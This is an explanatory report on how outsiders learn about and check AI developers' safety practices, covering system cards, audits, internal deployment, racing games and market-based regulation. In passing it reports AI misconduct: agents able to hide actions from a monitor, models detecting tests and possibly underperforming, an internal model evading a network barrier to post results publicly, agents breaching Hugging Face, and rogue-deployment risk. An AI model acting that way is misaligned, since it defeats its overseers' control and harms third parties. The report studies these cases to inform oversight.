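# Disclosure and Outside Observation of AI Developers' Safety Practices

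## What outsiders want to know about an AI developer's safety work

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train large AI models and offer them to others. Their staff look for ways a model could cause harm, build safeguards, protect the model from theft, monitor its use, and decide whether to release it. These activities, and the decisions based on them, are the developer's safety practices. Many people outside the company depend on these practices, which take place mostly within it.

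Disclosure is a developer's release of information about itself, to the public or to a named recipient such as a regulator. Observability is the extent to which outsiders can learn and check what the developer does. A developer can disclose a great deal and still be hard to observe if outsiders cannot check what it has released.

### Model behaviour and safety practices

Anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour, meaning how it responds to requests and tasks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk from AI, tests models with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts. A model should refuse the hazardous prompts and answer the harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives results for models from ten developers over a month in October and November 2026. Most scores changed little, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless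 prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. The test cannot show the practices behind that result, such as whether Anthropic loosened a safeguard on purpose, who approved the change, or what the company tested first.

Some failures in an AI developer's safety practices are invisible to its customers. One was a flaw in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found it when they examined the system in the summer of 2026. Agents could have used the flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

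Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders should look beyond the model because risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and the way a company governs itself. They call it an abstraction error to test one component and draw a conclusion about the whole. A model can also do harm without ever reaching the public, through internal deployment, which is the developer's use of it inside the company, often before any release.

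Behavioural tests are also less reliable because models increasingly recognise them. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of this than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as the blogger thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), warned that test results are hard to carry over to other settings, but he also saw "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Outsiders still need these tests as well as evidence about a company's practices, since a company can follow a careful procedure and still release a dangerous model.

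### Who needs the information, and for what decision

In 2020 OpenAI and its co-authors described the problem as a series of questions from people in different positions. A user deciding whether to give an AI system sensitive documents to translate asks whether it protects privacy as its maker claims. A regulator investigating an accident asks what steps led to it and what standard the company should have met. A developer asks whether its competitors follow good practice or cut corners, because the answer affects how much it can afford to spend on safety.

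The rival's worry is an economic one. A cautious developer bears higher costs, and a careless one can make the same claims for less. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, Brundage and colleagues expect adverse selection, a market in which the careless have the advantage. (How far buyers and insurers could discipline developers if they *could* tell them apart is the subject of market-based regulation, which comes later.)

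Business customers face legal as well as technical problems. The law on reasonable care in AI is unsettled, so a court may later find that a hospital was negligent to build a service on somebody else's model. The hospital therefore wants evidence, preferably from an independent source, of what it had good reason to believe when it bought the model. An insurer deciding whether to cover such a business, or the developer itself, and at what price, needs standardised figures that it can compare across companies. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether because they lack such figures. Investors need to know about competitors' practices as well as those of the company they fund, because a bad accident at one firm can set back a whole industry and reduce the value of their stake, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power.

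People who never use the product cannot protect themselves by switching supplier, so they need warning of what a model can do and, after an incident, an account of what happened. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* says that, now that OpenAI has put GPT-6.2 on general sale, banks must assume attackers have the same tools as their own security teams. A bank therefore has to plan its defences around a model that it may not have bought. Others have suffered more directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also mentions a hacked Australian government website among the incidents that companies admitted afterwards.

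In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This allegation concerns the company's practices, so records of how a model answers questions could hardly prove or disprove it. The state would need evidence of what managers knew and decided.

These needs require different strengths of proof. Brundage and colleagues note that a buyer may only want to reduce its uncertainty, while parties with little trust in one another need proof firm enough to support a binding commitment. A single standard would be too weak for some uses or too burdensome for others.

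### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them. Most center on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new precautions. Nine of the twelve companies set them, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for the automation of AI research.

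OpenAI's framework has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at either level, and also during development for those at Critical.

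METR found that all twelve frameworks covered restrictions on deployment, some oversight and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven covered protecting the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learnt and that a thief would need to copy it. Commitments that could burden the developer more were less common. Nine companies described conditions for halting a release, and eight described conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to tests that draw out a model's full abilities. Without such tests, a company may not notice that its model has already crossed a threshold.

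How useful a safety framework is to outsiders depends on its wording. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, which leaves the company to judge what is sufficient. xAI and the start-up Magic emphasise numerical thresholds, which are easier to hold a company to. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds, arguing that the science is young and needs flexibility. That is a fair point about the science, but with qualitative thresholds, readers who know what a company promised often cannot tell whether it kept the promise.

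A system card is the report that a developer issues with a particular model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The framework sets out the developer's rules, and the card reports how the developer applied them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, internal deployment, safeguards, how the company thinks harm could occur, and capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also has a change log for corrections.

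Developers make choices when they turn a test score into a risk level, and outsiders can see those choices only in a detailed card. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives an example from the card for GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model open only to approved organisations. The model correctly answered 78.3% of the questions in a test of hazardous biological knowledge, and OpenAI's indicative threshold for High was 80%. But safety training can make a model decline questions that it is able to answer, so OpenAI also calculated a more cautious score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. That score was 85.0%, which is above the threshold. If a developer published only that the unadjusted score was below the threshold, the statement would be true, but readers would not learn that the adjusted score was above it.

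Companies also use different scales. Anthropic treats its model Claude Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. OpenAI similarly distinguishes known from novel threats, but its levels also include conditions about who receives the help. A buyer comparing the two companies' cards has to work out how closely the levels match.

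### One claim, three treatments

A developer that claims to have tested a model for biological risk can publish the claim, prove it, or let somebody else check it.

A developer discloses its safety work when it publishes claims about it, as OpenAI does in the GPT-6.2 system card, where it lists its biological tests and concludes that the model meets the High threshold. The descriptions can be quite specific. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the description of Bio-Probe, a test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics. Using unpublished results makes the test better, because the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but it also prevents readers from rerunning the test, so they have to take OpenAI's score on trust.

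Proving the claim requires verification, which Brundage and colleagues define as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The evidence would have to show that the developer ran the tests on the model it later released, used the stated settings, and left out no unwelcome results. A difference in settings alone can make a score misleading. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI openly corrected a biology score in its card for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the model had had web search during the test, unlike the models it was compared with. The error was small, but it had stood since the card came out in early September, and readers could not have detected it from the score alone.

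Developers could make claims about their safety work easier to verify. The 2020 proposals from OpenAI and its co-authors included secure hardware and audit trails, which are records that let someone reconstruct what happened. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

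They define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An outside audit is done by a separate organisation that has access to non-public information. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that this access can make a large difference.

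OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model before release. Some had the full safeguards that customers would get, one had its biological classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content) switched off, and one had no biological safeguards at all. SecureBio asked each version for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With full safeguards, the model refused every time. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. The model's own training no longer provided a second layer of protection, so anyone who got past the classifiers would have met little resistance. A member of the public testing the finished product would have seen only refusals. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request.

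This is strong evidence about the model but weaker evidence for the original claim, because SecureBio ran its own tests and did not inspect how OpenAI had run its tests. A full audit of "we tested this model for biological risk" would also involve looking at the company's test records, talking to the staff who did the work, and checking how the company used the results in deciding whether to release the model. Brundage and colleagues found that, up to December 2025, outside assessors concentrated on models and comparatively rarely examined a company's organisation.

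Outside checks can also disagree. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's own High-level biology tests showed a slight decline from the previous model, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and another evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model underperformed because it detected that it was being tested, but differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement. A reader who saw only one of these results would get too simple a picture.

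### Four questions for any disclosure

The value of any disclosure to an outsider depends on what the developer reveals, to whom, when, and who can check it. Three cases from OpenAI in 2026 differ considerably on these points.

| Disclosure | What | To whom | When | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 system card | Test results, risk levels, safeguards, internal deployment | The public | 17 November, the day of release | Anyone, for the released model's behaviour; people with inside access, for the rest |
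| SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological capabilities and refusals, with safeguards on and off | OpenAI first, then the public | Final report to OpenAI on 13 November; public report on 2 December | Anyone can read the methods; repeating every test takes access to unreleased versions |
| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring | Weaknesses in an internal system | OpenAI in full, over 61 pages; the public in a broad summary | Review ended on 11 August; summary came out on 22 October | METR and Redwood examined the system, but not OpenAI's later repairs |

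Gaps in what a developer discloses often matter to outsiders. According to Brundage and colleagues, readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld a negative finding. NPR found that system cards can give little detail about how the developer reached its results.

Some details of safety work would help an attacker, so developers already withhold parts of their analysis of biological and chemical threats. A regulator or an auditor under a confidentiality agreement can receive what the public should not, but everybody else must then rely on the recipient's account. In the monitoring review, OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive material from the public summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose anything it removed.

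Each party needs safety information by a different deadline. SecureBio's preliminary findings reached OpenAI on 30 October, early enough for OpenAI to make repairs before release. SecureBio's public report came fifteen days after release, too late for a customer who signed up on the first day, though the system card had already summarized the results. Disclosures also go out of date because developers change safeguards and software after launch. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

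Checking a disclosure depends partly on access to the developer's employees. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It also depends on whether reviewers return to check that flaws have been fixed. Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, said that vulnerabilities had affected OpenAI's production safeguards. OpenAI told them it had patched every one, but they said they had not verified the fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the flaws are gone.

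## Why internal safety practices are hard to observe

OpenAI made those repairs on its own systems, which few outsiders can inspect. Most safety work also happens inside companies, in meetings, code and test logs, and outsiders learn about it only from the traces that become public.

### What stays inside and what gets out

Outsiders can see very little of the effort a developer puts into safety. Safety work takes staff time and money, and often slows development. A company also loses revenue from products it decides are too risky to build, according to Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Outsiders can count a company's job advertisements and published safety papers, but they cannot see how many hours its staff spent checking a particular model. A product that managers dropped for safety reasons may leave no public trace.

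Developers usually report a test to outsiders as a score and a paragraph of description in a system card. Two developers can run a test with the same name very differently. One may give the model tools, skilled users and a hundred attempts at each task, while the other enters a single prompt. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test.

When a safety researcher argues for a delay and a manager overrules her, the product that goes on sale looks the same as one that nobody objected to. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or approve a model early to meet its release date. They also warn of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves, so some objections never reach even the company's own records. Outsiders occasionally learn of a disagreement when someone resigns.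 Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (making models act as people intend), left in 2024 and revealed that he had disagreed with the company's leaders over its safety strategy, as Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* recalls. Such accounts tend to come late and leave out the managers' side, which may have included good reasons.

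Near misses are failures that could have caused serious harm but did not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several from the company's own use of a model built to work alone for long periods. In one, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the staff's chat service. The model got around a barrier to the internet and posted them on a public website for code, where competitors in a programming contest saw its method and copied it. Outsiders could see the posted results, but OpenAI did not explain how they had got there until 20 July 2026, several weeks after it had paused the model, added safeguards and put it back to work.

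That account also makes OpenAI look worse than a company that had the same problem and published nothing. Ranking developers by the near misses they admit to will tend to rate candid developers lower.

### Internal deployment

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that a model in internal deployment is already doing real work. It may be writing the company's code, running its experiments or analysing data about its users.

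The model a developer's staff use internally often differs from the product customers buy. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. The model may have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. An employee can rewrite its instructions in ways a customer cannot, and can do so carelessly or with bad intent. Tests of the public product therefore provide little evidence about these risks, even when both versions come from the same underlying model.

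A developer's internal models may be more capable than any available to the public. Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities useful for cyberattacks, for at least six weeks before announcing it.

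Developers keep some models internal for longer. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered an unreleased "Model 2". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He thinks there could be good reasons for not releasing it, for instance that it may be specialised for internal work or too dangerous. He also notes that Anthropic's report covers events only up to 15 July, which he considers a long delay at the current pace of development.

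A public release produces information whether or not the developer wants it to. Users complain, researchers run tests, journalists write stories and competitors look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, calls internally deployed systems the least transparent to AI researchers and acknowledges a significant gap in what its authors could learn about how companies use them.

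Even a developer that wants to report on its internal models has to decide when to do so. A product has versions and release dates that can serve as reporting points, but staff can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools and make several variants for different jobs. By March, the model may be rather different from the one the company assessed in January, even though no single change looked important enough to report.

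Internal models are worth watching for their own sake. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it hard to stop. METR could reach that conclusion because the four companies volunteered access and non-public information. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

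### Why so little of it shows

Safety practices are hard to observe partly because disasters are rare. Careful and careless developers both get through most years without one, so a clean record is weak evidence of care. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless developer has a 2% chance of a disaster each year and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. The careless developer has about a 90% chance of going five years without a disaster, and the careful one about 99%. If an observer starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, five clean years would raise their estimate that it is careful from 50% to only about 52%.

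Askell and colleagues argue that if buyers wait to see which products fail, customers and the public are exposed in the meantime, and some failures may be irreversible. Outsiders could learn more from smaller failures, which happen more often, but many of these are near misses that companies can keep to themselves.

Another cause is the lack of an agreed measure of good practice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that the science of evaluating advanced AI systems "remains nascent". A system's abilities are broad, change quickly and depend on how people use it, and developers often discover unexpected ones after release. Askell and colleagues add that nobody can try every possible input to a modern AI model, so experts with full technical knowledge may still disagree about whether it is safe. A company that spends a thousand hours on testing therefore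 cannot cite a standard to show that this is enough. Comparing companies with one another also will not reveal a danger that all of them neglect.

The records are also vast and technical. An AI agent may work for hours, days or weeks, and each run produces a long log of its actions. OpenAI found that its long-running model could take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result the company would not have approved. In response, it built a monitor that follows the whole sequence. An outsider with the same logs would need similar tools and people who understood the system well enough to recognise problems. Publishing everything would not solve this, and Askell and colleagues argue that full transparency is neither necessary nor always sufficient for holding a company to account.

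Developers have good reasons to withhold information, because their models and their methods of building and testing them are valuable trade secrets. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have cause to fear leaks to competitors, and that material given to a regulator can be exposed by a security breach or released under a public-records law.

Developers also have security reasons to withhold information. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that the results of dangerous-capability tests and the techniques for drawing out a model's abilities could help someone misuse a similar model. Published tests can also lose their value, because a developer could train its models to pass them without making the models less dangerous. The paper therefore suggests that developers and auditors keep some tests private.

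But a careless company can give the same reasons for secrecy. An outsider who learns that a developer has withheld a test cannot tell whether publishing it would have been dangerous or merely embarrassing. Competition probably makes this worse, since racing is likely to promote secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Information kept from the public can still be shared with regulators, however. Kwon and Casper mention that the American nuclear regulator's inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must send detailed trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before starting a trial.

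### Two hard cases

If a developer accurately reports that its model failed every task in a test of dangerous abilities, the model may be harmless, or the testers may have done a poor job of finding out what it can do. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats the result of such a test as an estimate of a lower bound, meaning the system can do at least what the testers saw and perhaps more.

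If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time, while a hundred will all fail only about 0.6% of the time. The developer could write "no successful attempts" in either case, so readers need to know how many attempts it made. More attempts help little if they all use the same bad instructions or leave out a tool that a real attacker would have.

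The developer therefore discloses the score, but the practice behind it remains hard to observe. To judge the testing, an outsider needs to know how many attempts the testers made, what tools and time they had, how skilled they were and whether the model was refusing tasks it could do. Even then, the field has no settled standard for deciding whether the effort was adequate. The developer may not know either. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can underinvest in safety unintentionally because it fails to foresee the consequences. Giving outsiders access to its records would let them see what it did, and might show the company something it had missed.

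The other case is a company cutting testing short before a release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with its competitors.

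Tests done in a short period can still be good, because better software may let a team do in a week what once took a month, and work on an earlier version of a model can carry over to the next. But here the sources complained about the quality of the testing as well as its length, and some of them had taken part in it. A system card could list every test the company ran and omit that the testers had asked for more time.

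The length of a testing period is much easier to check than its quality. If developers chose to publish the start date, the end date and the version of the model, outsiders would have most of what they need to check the length, and attackers would learn almost nothing useful. In 2025, outsiders instead learned how long testing lasted from anonymous sources, whose account they could not check.

### What happens when rivals cannot see each other's care

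Other developers are among the outsiders who cannot see a company's internal safety practices. OpenAI and its co-authors warned in 2020 that the difficulty of checking safety claims could encourage competing developers to cut corners. In 2019, Askell and colleagues had described how this might happen. If one company spends less on safety in order to move faster, its competitors expect to fall behind, so they have a reason to spend less too. They may all end up in much the same competitive positions as before, but with more dangerous products.

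This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Here, companies cooperate by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and they can still compete on everything else. The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that this may not hold in AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and the market make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker.

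A small game shows what observability adds. Two developers each choose whether to be careful. The table lists developer A's payoff first and developer B's second.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts corners | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely in games of this kind:

- Each developer is more confident that the other will be careful.
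- Both gain more when both are careful (the 3 is higher).
- A developer loses less by being the only careful one (the 0 is higher).
- A developer gains less by being the only one to cut corners (the 5 is lower).
- Both do worse when neither is careful (the 1 is lower).

With the payoffs in the table, if the developers play only once, confidence about what the other will do gives neither a reason to be careful. If B is careful, A earns 5 by cutting corners and 3 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A earns 1 by cutting corners and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever it believes about B, and the same is true for B.

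Repeating the game gives each developer something to lose. Suppose both start out careful, and each round in which one cheats carries a probability *p* that the other finds out. After a discovery, neither is careful again. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A developer that cheats gains 2 at once, because it earns 5 instead of 3. If its rival finds out, it loses 2 in every later round, because it earns 1 instead of 3. That stream of losses is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, and it arrives with probability *p*. Care lasts only if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

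2*p*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + *p*).

If cheating always comes to light, *p* is 1 and a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to keep the developers careful. If it comes to light one time in ten, they need a discount factor of about 0.91. If it never does, no discount factor below 1 is enough.

The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the race goes on for another round. A factor of 0.5 then means that the developers expect two rounds in all, and 0.91 means that they expect eleven. Companies that believe a decisive breakthrough is close may not expect the race to last that long. A larger prize would also raise the required discount factor. If a developer that cut corners alone earned 9 instead of 5, the factor would rise to 0.75 with certain detection and to about 0.97 with detection one time in ten.

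The result assumes that there are no false alarms, so a careful developer is never blamed for cheating. It also assumes that a careful developer cannot infer cheating from its own earnings, even though in the table they fall from 3 to 0 when its rival cheats. This is reasonable only if earnings vary a lot for other reasons. Finally, it assumes that cheating missed in one round is never discovered later, and that retaliation lasts forever.

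False alarms would make lasting care much harder to sustain. If each round in which both developers are careful has a probability *f* of ending in a mistaken accusation, the required discount factor becomes 1/(1 + *p* − 2*f*). With a 10% chance of detection, a false-alarm rate of 5% is enough to make lasting care impossible. Poor information about a rival can therefore be nearly as bad as none. Askell and colleagues recommend a degree of forgiveness so that one error or misreading does not start a spiral of distrust.

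One paper on cooperation between AI companies assumes that each company fully understands what the other does. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplification, and that in practice it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement. It notes that in debates over autonomous weapons, some parties gave the difficulty of monitoring others as a reason not to accept strict rules. It proposes selective openness, in which developers could explain their release decisions, let outside visitors into the laboratory, or open particular systems to detailed inspection. They could do this in small steps, each waiting for the other to reciprocate, so that neither risks much at any one stage.

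### Can rivals know too much?

Some kinds of openness may make an AI race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly; otherwise, there is a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much each team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

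For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, because both choose full safety. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions to stay ahead, while one that does not know where either team stands has less to gain from doing so.

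Public knowledge of capabilities can carry less risk than private knowledge. With both enmity and μ at 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capabilities and 67% when they also know each other's. It is lowest, at 50%, when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private and public.

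The objection is serious, but it is about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues vary only what teams know about their rivals' capabilities. They assume that every team can work out how its rivals will trade safety for speed, so no team in the model can promise to be careful and then secretly cut corners. The repeated game is about that kind of cheating. A developer could let its rivals confirm that it ran the tests it had promised, gave its testers the agreed time and followed its own rule for halting a release, without revealing how powerful its AI system is. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust when teams need to reach an agreement.

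In practice, it is hard to disclose safety practices without revealing capabilities, because safety frameworks tie precautions to capabilities. A company that announces "High" safeguards for biology may also be telling rivals that its model is good at biology. Anthropic's risk report revealed to competitors that the company had an unreleased model better than Mythos Preview at doing its researchers' work. A developer can avoid this by confirming its procedures and withholding the scores, but then outsiders can't judge whether the precautions match the danger.

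## How market-based regulation uses compliance information

Market-based regulation relies on buyers, insurers, investors or licensed private regulators to reward compliance and punish non-compliance. They all need compliance information, which is evidence of whether a developer has met a rule, a standard or a commitment of its own. Knowing that a developer has been careless is of little use to outsiders who have no power over it, but governments can fine a developer that breaks the law, and customers, insurers and investors can also cost it money.

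### Who applies the pressure

In the simplest form of market-based regulation, customers learn about developers' safety practices and buy from the more careful ones. The government's only role may be to make developers publish the information in a form customers can use.

An insurer has a stronger motive than most customers to check a developer's safety practices, because it loses money when a developer it covers causes harm. It can charge a careless developer more, refuse to cover it, or require an outside audit before covering it.

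Large buyers can write safety conditions into their contracts, and governments are among the largest. In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on how the state buys and uses AI. Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* describes it as a way to shape the market through public purchasing. The order covers certifications for AI vendors on illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). It also asks officials to recommend reforms to the state's powers to suspend contractors or bar them from state work.

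Investors can ask for evidence before they put money in. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* advises them to find out whether a company has had an AI audit, what the auditor found and how the company fixed it, and to ask more questions if there has been no audit.

The most ambitious form is the regulatory market, which *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed for AI. The government licenses private regulators, and every developer must choose one and pay for its services. Although a developer can ignore a worried customer and look for another, it cannot do business without a regulator.

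### What has to be true for this to work

The argument that market pressure will make developers safer has five premises:

- Somebody with bargaining power over the developer cares about safety.
- The information is accurate, and it allows a comparison between developers.
- It arrives before that party makes its decision.
- That party can switch to another developer or charge the careless one more.
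- A developer that is found out loses more than it saved by being careless.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied American disclosure rules in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They concluded that disclosure works when people use the information in choices they already make, and companies notice those choices and respond. One of their examples is the hygiene grade that diners see in a Los Angeles restaurant's window before they go in. AI has no equivalent yet, since system cards are long and technical and few customers have a habit of reading one before they buy.

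Some powerful buyers care about safety, but mostly about risks to themselves. A bank wants to know that a model will not leak its clients' data, and a state agency wants to avoid a discrimination lawsuit. None of the three areas in California's vendor certifications concerns whether the developer tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. The state could add such a condition, and a developer would have to meet it to get the contract. Individual users have little bargaining power, since losing one subscriber costs a developer almost nothing. Investors have much more, but they also profit when a company moves quickly, so they may not use it to ask for more testing.

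Accuracy and comparability are harder to ensure. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha and co-authors, examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible for AI. A disclosure rule can fail because there is no agreed way to measure what it requires, or because no agency has the staff to check the answers. Measurement is getting harder as products become more complex. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system of several agents adds many sources of variation to the result, which she called "a mess." Buyers who compare two developers on such results may favor one because of chance variation.

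Another risk is that buyers will reward whatever is easiest to compare. If insurers gave discounts based on the number of tests a developer ran, developers would have a financial incentive to run many cheap tests and skip expensive ones. This could misdirect safety work even if the reported information were accurate.

When compliance information is needed depends on who is using it to make a decision. Insurance policies usually come up for renewal every year, so an insurer can ask for new evidence each time. A government can demand evidence before signing a contract. A customer who signs up on the day of release has to rely on what the developer has published by then. When a developer uses a model only internally, no customer makes a decision about that model, so the developer's insurers, its investors or a private regulator would have to ask about it.

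Buyers can switch developers most easily when several offer similar products. A company that has built its software around one model must rewrite and retest it before using another, and the more careful developer's model may be worse at the job. A buyer that can't switch may still have other options, such as withholding part of the payment until the developer produces the evidence.

### What carelessness must cost

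Suppose a developer can save $20 million by skipping a testing step, with a 5% chance that anyone finds out. If it cares only about money, it will skip the step unless the expected loss exceeds the saving. The expected loss is the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if detected, so that loss must exceed $20 million ÷ 0.05, or $400 million, to deter the developer.

Better detection can replace harsher punishment. To deter a violation worth $20 million to a developer, the loss from being caught must exceed $200 million if the chance of detection is 10%, but only $40 million if it is 50%. Market-based regulation therefore depends even more on good information than on customers' anger.

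The $400 million is lost profit, so a developer that keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales as profit would have to lose $1 billion in sales. A developer with $40 billion in yearly sales might well lose that much in a scandal, since it is only 2.5% of the total. A start-up with $200 million in yearly sales does not have $1 billion to lose, so the threat of losing customers cannot fully deter it.

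Delay and false accusations both raise the required loss. If the loss comes three years after the saving, and the company discounts future money by a sixth per year, the loss must exceed about $690 million. If outsiders wrongly accuse a company that completed the step 1% of the time, completing it lowers the chance of punishment by only four percentage points, from 5% to 1%, and the loss must exceed $500 million even without a delay.

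Buyers can avoid much of this problem by refusing to sign until the developer shows records of the completed step, rather than waiting for a scandal and depending on the 5% chance. This catches every developer that can't produce the records, so a cheat would have to forge them. Insurance and procurement therefore look more promising than publishing information and hoping that customers react, provided the buyer or its auditor can tell good records from bad ones.

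### Harm to people who buy nothing

The worst harms from AI could fall mostly on people who are not the developer's customers. If a criminal uses a model to help make a biological weapon, few of the victims will be customers, and no customer will have considered the victims' losses when choosing a developer. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Some customers may even prefer a less careful developer, because a model with weak safeguards refuses fewer of their requests, and better information would help them find one.

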